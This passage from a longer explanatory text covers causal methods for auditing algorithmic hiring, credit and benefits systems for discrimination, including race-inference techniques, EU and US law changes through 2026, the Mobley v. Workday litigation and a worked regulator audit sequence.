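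Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, reached a less confident conclusion from the same census data. One algorithm found a direct path from sex to salary and several indirect paths. Another also found a direct path from sex, but none from race. A third left most relationships unresolved and found a definite path only from marital status. No path from a protected attribute appeared in all three graphs.

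The two studies differ mainly in their assumptions. Valério and colleagues ruled out hidden variables and any influence on sex, and both restrictions reduce disagreement. Ruling out influences on sex is easy to defend, since a person's occupation cannot change the sex they were born with. Ruling out hidden variables is much harder to defend for census records that omit, for example, length of service.

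Zanna and colleagues propose that auditors attach a "Causal Card" to each finding, stating which causal graphs they considered, what the data omit and whether the finding is stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved. They also warn against treating "we found no path from race under this graph" as if it meant "race has no effect". In court, a company might present the first statement as proof that it had not discriminated.

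*Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) compares an expert's causal graph with one produced by a causal discovery algorithm, using the records of 299 heart-failure patients. The estimated direct effect of gender on death changed from −6.9 percentage points under the expert's graph to 3.2 under the discovered one, and the indirect effect from −4.5 to 5.0. The standard deviations under the expert's graph exceeded 39 points, so these changes in sign could easily be noise. With so few patients, an auditor could not have drawn a conclusion even if everyone had agreed on the graph. The clearer result is that all but one of the mediators in the expert's graph became confounders in the discovered one.

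### What current software computes

Software has made the calculations easy. Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction* describes an open-source package from Amazon, presented in 2025, that can divide a gap in a dataset of 50,000 people into direct, indirect and spurious effects in about two seconds. The package does not choose the causal graph, so the user must say which variables are mediators and which are confounders, as well as supply the data. The package also divides differences in error rates in a similar way, tests counterfactual fairness for individuals, and can compare combined groups, such as Black women and white men.

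On COMPAS data, Mahajan attributes 15 points of a 33-point gap in predicted reoffending between Black and white defendants to the direct effect of race. Rho and colleagues' analysis of the COMPAS scores includes no direct effect of race. They studied a different outcome and compared Black defendants with everyone else, so the total gaps should differ. But whether an analysis has a direct path depends on its causal graph, not on the size of the total gap.

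The division of error rates holds the true outcome constant, so the package cannot separate the effects when there are mediators. It therefore removes the mediators and retrains the model, which means an auditor would be examining a model that nobody uses. On the Adult data, the retrained model gave everyone the same answer, which left no differences in error rates to explain.

The package can also produce contradictory results. For a set of law-school records, Mahajan reports that race had a direct effect of 0.55 on predicted grades and an indirect effect of 0.43, with no confounders. Mahajan also reports that changing individuals' race altered the prediction by only 0.001, and concludes that groups and individuals can be treated differently. But without confounders, the average change for individuals should equal the total effect, about 0.98. The two calculations must use different fitted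 models, and an auditor should find out why before reporting either result.

Ferrara's thesis describes CONDOR, a method for auditors who can see a system's inputs and rankings but cannot run it. CONDOR tests whether the ranking depends on the protected attribute among people with the same relevant inputs. The test requires no causal graph, but the auditor has to decide which inputs are relevant.

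### When the protected attribute is missing

All these methods require knowing each applicant's group, which many companies do not record. US lenders generally may not ask for race except on mortgage applications. Regulators and lenders have therefore estimated race from surname and address using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which starts with the racial composition of people with the applicant's surname and adjusts it for where the applicant lives.

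Suppose that 75 per cent of people with an applicant's surname are white and 25 per cent are Black, and that a Black person is six times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are 25 × 6 to 75 × 1, or two to one, which gives a probability of 67 per cent. An auditor who assigns a race only when its probability is above 80 per cent would leave this applicant out. A lower threshold includes more people but misclassifies more of them. Inferring race from surname and neighbourhood works best in segregated neighbourhoods, so the people it identifies may not be typical of their group.

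Errors usually make a gap look smaller, because each estimated group contains members of the other. If the errors are unrelated to the decision within each true group, then

measured gap = true gap × (share correct in estimated group 0 + share correct in estimated group 1 − 1)

If the estimates are correct for 90 per cent of the people placed in group 0 and 80 per cent of those placed in group 1, the 18-point gap in the hiring example shrinks to 12.6 points. An auditor who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation.

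The correction fails if the system uses the same information as the estimate. Suppose the auditor of the hiring formula does not know applicants' groups and assigns everyone in the region to group 1 and everyone else to group 0. These guesses are correct for 75 and 67 per cent of people. The formula also penalises living in the region, so the estimated groups differ partly because of the penalty itself:

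| Method | Gap |
|---|---|
| True groups | 18 points |
| Assign everyone by region | 15.8 points |
| Assign by region, then correct for errors | 38 points |
| Weight each person by the probability of belonging to each group | 6.3 points |

When an auditor estimates applicants' groups from their surnames and addresses, the errors may be related to the decision if the model uses postcodes or anything that varies with them. The auditor can reduce this risk by asking a sample of applicants for their actual group and checking whether the errors are related to the decision.

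### EU rules on sensitive data

In the EU, collecting the missing information can be unlawful. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation among them. Sex and age are not on the list, so an employer can check for a gap between men and women under the ordinary rules on personal data. Checking for discrimination by ethnicity or disability is harder. Guessing ethnicity from a surname does not avoid the prohibition, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that Article 9 also covers sensitive information inferred from other data.

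The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, created a limited permission for bias testing. The permission originally applied only to providers, the companies that develop AI systems, and only for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that permission with a new Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

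Article 4a also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, and it extends to AI systems that are not high-risk. The warehouse company could therefore use ethnicity data to test screening software it had bought, which the earlier permission did not allow. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
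- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

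The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, describe bias detection as a substantial public interest. This connects Article 4a to an existing exception in Article 9 of the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities had reviewed the proposal in January 2026 and, as the National Law Review reports, asked for a clearly limited scope and a strict necessity requirement. Article 4a permits bias testing by deployers and of systems that are not high-risk, but does not require it.

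The ban on access by other parties makes independent audits difficult. A company that relies on Article 4a apparently cannot give an outside auditor its file of applicants' ethnicities. It could run the auditor's code on its own computers and hand over only the totals, but the auditor would then have to trust that the company had used the right file. A rejected applicant may also sue after the company has corrected the model and deleted the data, as it must. By then, the figures from the original test may be the only evidence of the gap, so the company should keep them with the version of the model it tested.

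## What regulators can test under current law

If a US federal agency and a European equality body obtained the same figures on a hiring model in late 2026, the federal agency would be under orders not to pursue disparate impact, although Congress has not repealed the doctrine. The equality body could pursue both direct and indirect discrimination, but the company would not yet have to keep much of the documentation the EU's AI Act will require.

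### Federal enforcement in the United States

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed all agencies to give low priority to enforcing any statute or regulation to the extent that it includes disparate-impact liability. Agencies had 45 days to review pending cases and 90 days to review existing consent judgments and injunctions. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition that opposes the policy, says in *Trump's Executive Order* that this pushed agencies to ask courts to lift judgments they had already won.

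The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its staff in September 2025 to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact. It has also deleted its guidance on measuring adverse impact in hiring software, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its rules against unintentional discrimination by recipients of federal money. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation.

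An executive order cannot amend a statute, so private claimants keep the rights that Congress gave them:

| Area | Federal agencies | Private disparate-impact claims under federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The EEOC has stopped pursuing disparate impact | Available under Title VII and the disability and age statutes, though courts disagree about job applicants' age claims |
| Housing and mortgages | HUD has proposed to repeal its regulation | Available under the Fair Housing Act |
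| Other credit | The credit regulation no longer recognises disparate impact | Available only if a court rejects the regulator's reading of the statute |
| Federally funded programmes | The Justice Department has repealed its rules | Not available since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) |

Federal agencies can still pursue disparate treatment in all four areas.

### The effects test in credit

Regulation B, the federal credit regulation, had recognised disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test, effective 21 July 2026. Under the new official commentary, a neutral criterion violates the regulation only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on a protected characteristic. This matches the oldest meaning of proxy discrimination, which depends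 on motive.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) defends the change mainly by citing the wording of the statute. The Supreme Court has found disparate-impact liability in laws that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which bans acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit statute has no such phrase. It forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" the listed attributes.

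Opponents of the rule replied that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, the case that created the doctrine, and that a 1976 Senate report endorsed looking at the effects of a creditor's practices. Their best argument is that in *Inclusive Communities* the Court read another section of the Fair Housing Act, on mortgages and similar transactions, to cover disparate impact. Like the credit statute, that section prohibits discrimination without mentioning effects. The CFPB answers that the section has an exemption for property appraisers that would serve no purpose if the law reached only intentional discrimination, and that the credit statute has no comparable exemption.

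Lower courts have given little guidance on whether the credit statute covers disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have found that it does, but neither analysed its text, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more have assumed that it does without deciding the question.

On 27 May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued to overturn the rule. One of them, SolasAI, sells software that searches for less discriminatory models. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, where a majority may well agree with the CFPB.

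Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so a borrower can still sue and argue that the CFPB has misread the statute. But the statute protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. So a borrower who is refused a loan under the current rule might convince a court that the rule is wrong but still receive nothing.

The CFPB declined to say whether statistics alone can prove disparate treatment, because it considers that a question for the courts. It also declined lenders' request to confirm that they may keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance.

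### State laws

State law now matters more for loans that the Fair Housing Act does not cover, such as credit cards and car finance. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that practices with a disparate impact may violate state law. In May 2026, Maryland added a ban on discriminatory effects to its housing law.

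Some states also have laws or rules that apply directly to software. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use artificial intelligence that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or to use zip codes as a proxy for one. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that cover automated tools in hiring, housing and lending. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. They also make an employer's bias testing and its response to the results relevant evidence in a discrimination case.

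An auditor has to run different proxy tests under different laws. California's definition of a proxy depends on correlation, so an auditor can begin by measuring how well an input predicts the protected attribute. Under the federal credit rule, even a perfect correlation would prove little without evidence of intent.

In the 2025 order, President Trump asked the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact. The order itself does not override any of those rules.

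### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most prominent US case on hiring software began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose products score and sort job applications for employers. Mobley is Black and over 40, and he has anxiety and depression. Employers using the software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs.

In Mobley v. Workday, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled in July 2024 that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer delegates screening to it. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to exclude anyone. In May 2025 she allowed him to notify other applicants over 40 so they could join his age claim. More than 15,000 have done so.

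Bussing concludes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the court's order of 6 March 2026 on parts of the complaint changed little. On 22 June, Judge Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed even for people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a claim that the software uses employment gaps and similar signs as proxies for disability. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

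Lin has also held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age statute. Two appeals courts in other parts of the country allow only existing employees to bring such claims. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal this point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the group of older applicants and to refuse class treatment for the other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that the case concerns three features, which two companies built using different data. Workday also argues that each of its more than 11,500 customers decides whether to switch the features on and how to configure them, and says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the group. The court had not ruled on either request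 by early December.

Workday's last point concerns records more than causal inference. A feature that never scored an applicant had no effect on that application, so the plaintiffs need logs showing which features ran. They also need to know how each employer used the results. Suppose a feature puts 45 per cent of younger applicants and 30 per cent of older ones in its top category. If one employer interviews everyone in that category and another ignores it, the feature adds 15 percentage points to the gap in interview rates at the first and nothing at the second, although the gap in scores is the same at both. The plaintiffs could therefore use evidence about scores for the whole group but would need evidence about interviews from each employer. Workday gave them a list of customers in October 2025, and months later they had not subpoenaed any of those customers.

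Each claim requires different evidence:

- For the age claim, the plaintiffs need the effect of each feature on the gap between older and younger applicants. They do not have to explain why older applicants score lower. The defence is also easier than under Title VII, because an employer escapes liability if it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. It does not have to show that no less discriminatory model existed.
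- For race and sex, the same measurement would support a disparate-impact claim under Title VII, where the stricter business necessity defence applies.
- For disability, group statistics are less useful, because conditions differ so much. The disability statute also covers criteria that screen out an individual because of a disability. An applicant could show that illness caused an employment gap, and that the software would have ranked the same application above the cut-off without the gap.
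- For a renewed claim of intentional discrimination, a flip test could show that the software responds to race or age. The plaintiffs would still need evidence of what Workday knew and intended.

Workday said in a statement quoted by Claims Journal that its technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits. If correct, that would be a strong answer to a claim of disparate treatment, but it would not answer the age claim, which assumes that the criteria are neutral.

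### Enforcement in the European Union

The EU discrimination directives already apply to automated decisions. The AI Act will add duties for developers and users of high-risk systems, including software for hiring, credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding eligibility for public benefits. Developers will have to examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation and build in logging. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including all those named above.

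Every member state has an equality body, a public institution that promotes equal treatment and helps victims of discrimination. Two directives adopted in 2024 strengthened these bodies and gave member states until 19 June 2026 to put the new rules into national law. An equality body must be able to investigate suspected discrimination, get effective access to the information it needs, and issue an opinion or a binding decision. It must also be able to take part in court proceedings, and each state can choose among several ways to allow this.

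Under the AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation the Act requires. If that is not enough to establish whether discrimination occurred, they can ask the national authority supervising AI to organise technical testing. Until December 2027, a developer of hiring software may have little of this documentation. An equality body that wants to run a flip test before then has to rely on its general powers of investigation under national law.

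Rejected applicants have less access to information than regulators do. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that an employer need not tell a rejected applicant whether it hired someone else or on what criteria. However, the court also held that refusing to disclose any information can help to establish a presumption of discrimination.

Data protection law also gives individuals a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that an explanation of how far different personal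 data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The explanation the Court suggested is a flip test on one person's data. A rejected applicant might learn that she would have passed without her career gap, which shows that the penalty for the gap harmed her. To show indirect discrimination, she would still need figures on how the penalty affects men and women, and the right of access does not cover other people's data. An equality body could get these figures by collecting explanations from many applicants or by obtaining the company's records.

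### Tests that regulators have written

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have an independent auditor test certain hiring tools each year and to publish the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of sex and race or ethnicity. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate, as under the four-fifths rule.

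If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median. This can hide a large disparity. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, and 150 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

The city sets no minimum ratio. The audit does not cover age or disability, so it would not have tested Mobley's age claim. An employer new to a tool may also rely on data from other employers, so its published ratio might describe people who applied to other companies for different jobs and were ranked with different settings.

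In September 2023, Colorado's insurance regulator drafted a rule with a different test for life insurance. Insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then use regression to compare approval rates and premiums by race. They could control only for the type and size of the policy, age, sex and tobacco use. If approval rates still differed by at least 5 percentage points, or premiums by at least 5 per cent, and the difference was statistically significant, insurers would have to examine the individual variables taken from outside data.

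The choice of control variables determines which causal paths from race to premiums the test allows. If social conditions linked to race lead one group to smoke more, controlling for tobacco use accepts the higher premiums that follow. If credit history is not a control, any effect that passes through it stays in the result. The draft fixes the list of controls in advance, whereas an insurer's own statistician could otherwise choose controls that favour the company. But the remaining difference is not a direct effect of race, because it includes every effect that passes through variables outside the list.

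The old effects test for credit followed the Title VII case law and had no formula. The four tests would produce different figures for the employer with the 18-point gap:

| Test | Quantity measured | Result in the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's impact ratio | Total disparity, expressed as a ratio | 0.62 |
| Colorado's draft, with the skills test as the only permitted control | Disparity left among people with the same test result | 12 points |
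| Former credit rule, applied to the career-gap penalty | Effect of one practice on the gap | 3 points |
| Explanation under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Effect of one person's career gap on their own result | 10 points |

None of them isolates the 5-point deduction for belonging to group 1. A regulator has to add a flip test to find disparate treatment.

### An audit sequence

Suppose that a regulator examines software a city uses to select benefit claims for investigation. The claimants are 8,000 people from the majority ethnic group and 2,000 from a minority. Everyone has a 2 per cent chance of investigation, and three criteria increase it:

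| Criterion | Added chance | Majority claimants affected | Minority claimants affected | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income varies from month to month | 4 points | 25% | 50% | 1.0 point |
| Shares an address with other adults | 6 points | 10% | 30% | 1.2 points |
| Asked for letters in another language | 5 points | 2% | 40% | 1.9 points |

The regulator first defines the legal question. In the EU, Directive 2000/43/EC covers social protection, so both direct and indirect discrimination are relevant. In the United States, a federal agency would now ask only whether the city used ethnicity, or chose a criterion because of it. Before seeing any results, the regulator should also record the software version, the period and the groups to compare, so that nobody can choose them to produce a particular answer.

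The regulator next runs flip tests, which change an input and check whether the software's output changes. Changing a claimant's name has no effect, because the software does not read names and has no field for ethnicity. Changing the language request raises the chance of investigation by 5 percentage points. Flip tests come early because they require neither data on real claimants' ethnicity nor a causal graph of society.

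The regulator then finds that the city investigates 3.7 per cent of majority claimants and 7.8 per cent of minority claimants, a gap of 4.1 percentage points with a margin of error of about 1.2. Rerunning the software without each criterion in turn reduces the gap by the amounts in the table. Removing language requests reduces it most, although a shared address carries a larger penalty.

The regulator can use that result to decide where to test for proxies. Of the 960 people who asked for letters in another language, 800 (83 per cent) belong to the minority. The criterion does not correspond exactly to ethnicity, and the Court of Justice does not treat a single factor such as birthplace as enough to establish ethnic origin. The regulator should therefore ask why the city adopted the criterion. Suppose the software learned from staff choices from earlier years, and adding ethnicity to the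 model reduces the language penalty from 5 points to 1. Most of the penalty would then reflect a past tendency to pick minority claimants.

To check the justification, the regulator needs to know whether the criterion finds overpayments. Past investigations are a poor guide, because the city learned nothing about the claims it didn't investigate. A random sample of claims would be better. If overpayments were equally common in sampled claims with and without a language request, the criterion would serve no purpose. Dropping it would free 48 of the city's 452 investigations. If the city used those to investigate 48 other claims chosen at random, the total would stay the same and the gap would be 2.2 points.

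Finally, the regulator reports the causal graph and any disputed arrows. One person might argue that ethnicity influences whether people share an address, and another that a long history of poor housing explains both. The address criterion has a 1.2-point effect under both graphs. But how much of the gap ethnicity itself causes depends on which graph is correct, so the report should give a separate figure for each.

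| Step | Data needed | What the result would prove in US law | What the result would prove in EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the legal question | The applicable law, the decision and the software version | Nothing yet, but it determines whether impact is relevant | Nothing yet, but it determines which attributes and sectors are relevant |
| Flip inputs | Access to the software and realistic cases | A reversed decision is evidence of but-for causation; intent needs more | Strong evidence of direct discrimination, if the input is the attribute or inextricably linked to it |
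| Measure the gap | Results and each person's group | Part of an initial impact case; limited evidence of intent | Possible evidence of a particular disadvantage, which can shift the burden of proof |
| Remove criteria one at a time | The same data and the ability to rerun the software | That a specific practice causes the disparity | That a specific rule causes the disadvantage |
| Test proxies | All inputs, group data and design records | Possible evidence of pretext or intent | Direct discrimination if the link is inextricable or the motive was the group; otherwise support for an indirect claim |
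| Check justification and alternatives | A sound measure of the aim, and other workable models | Whether business necessity fails or a better alternative exists | Whether the means were appropriate and necessary |
| Report the graph | Assumptions, missing variables and disputed arrows | How much weight an expert's estimate deserves | The same |

The order of the tests can change when access is limited. A regulator who has only records should start by measuring the disparity in outcomes between groups, and an equality body with a single complaint might start by changing the data in that person's file to see whether the decision changes. But checking the justification for criteria before testing the effect of removing them wastes effort, because an employer does not have to justify a criterion that contributes nothing to the disparity.

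### Proxy tests when only treatment counts

A federal credit examiner can no longer treat an unjustified gap in outcomes between groups as a violation of Regulation B. Proxy tests remain useful because the new commentary still covers neutral criteria intended as proxies for protected characteristics. Using such criteria remains fully prohibited, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

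Suppose two banks each deduct 12 points from applicants in a mostly Black district. The examiner fits a model of actual repayment for each bank and adds race as a variable. At the first bank, the district penalty falls to 11 points, so the district predicts repayment for reasons other than race. At the second, it falls to 1 point, which leaves little support for the bank's stated business reason. This does not prove intent, since software may have chosen the district automatically, but it gives the examiner good reason to ask who approved the input, what else the bank tried and whether anyone discussed the district's residents.

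A bank that keeps using the district after seeing these results does not, by that fact alone, discriminate intentionally. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), Massachusetts gave military veterans priority for public jobs, although over 98 per cent of them were men. The Supreme Court held that foreseeing this effect did not amount to intending it. Legislators must have chosen the policy "because of", not merely "in spite of", the effect. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts apply the same idea to statutes that require intent. A bank that keeps an input with no remaining business purpose has more to explain than Massachusetts, which had a reason for rewarding veterans.

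Examiners may have to run their own tests. Regulation B prevents agencies from obtaining the results of some voluntary self-tests if the lender corrects the problems it finds. The protection covers tests that generate new data, such as fictitious applications, but not analyses of existing loan files. An examiner can therefore demand the loan files but perhaps not the results of the lender's flip tests.

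Other enforcers can use the results where the law allows agencies to share them. If a proxy test on mortgage data shows a large disparity but no sign of intent, the borrowers may still have a claim under the Fair Housing Act, and a state regulator may have one under state law. The credit statute allows claims up to five years after a violation, so if an examiner finds evidence of intent in a 2026 decision, that evidence could still support a case in 2031.
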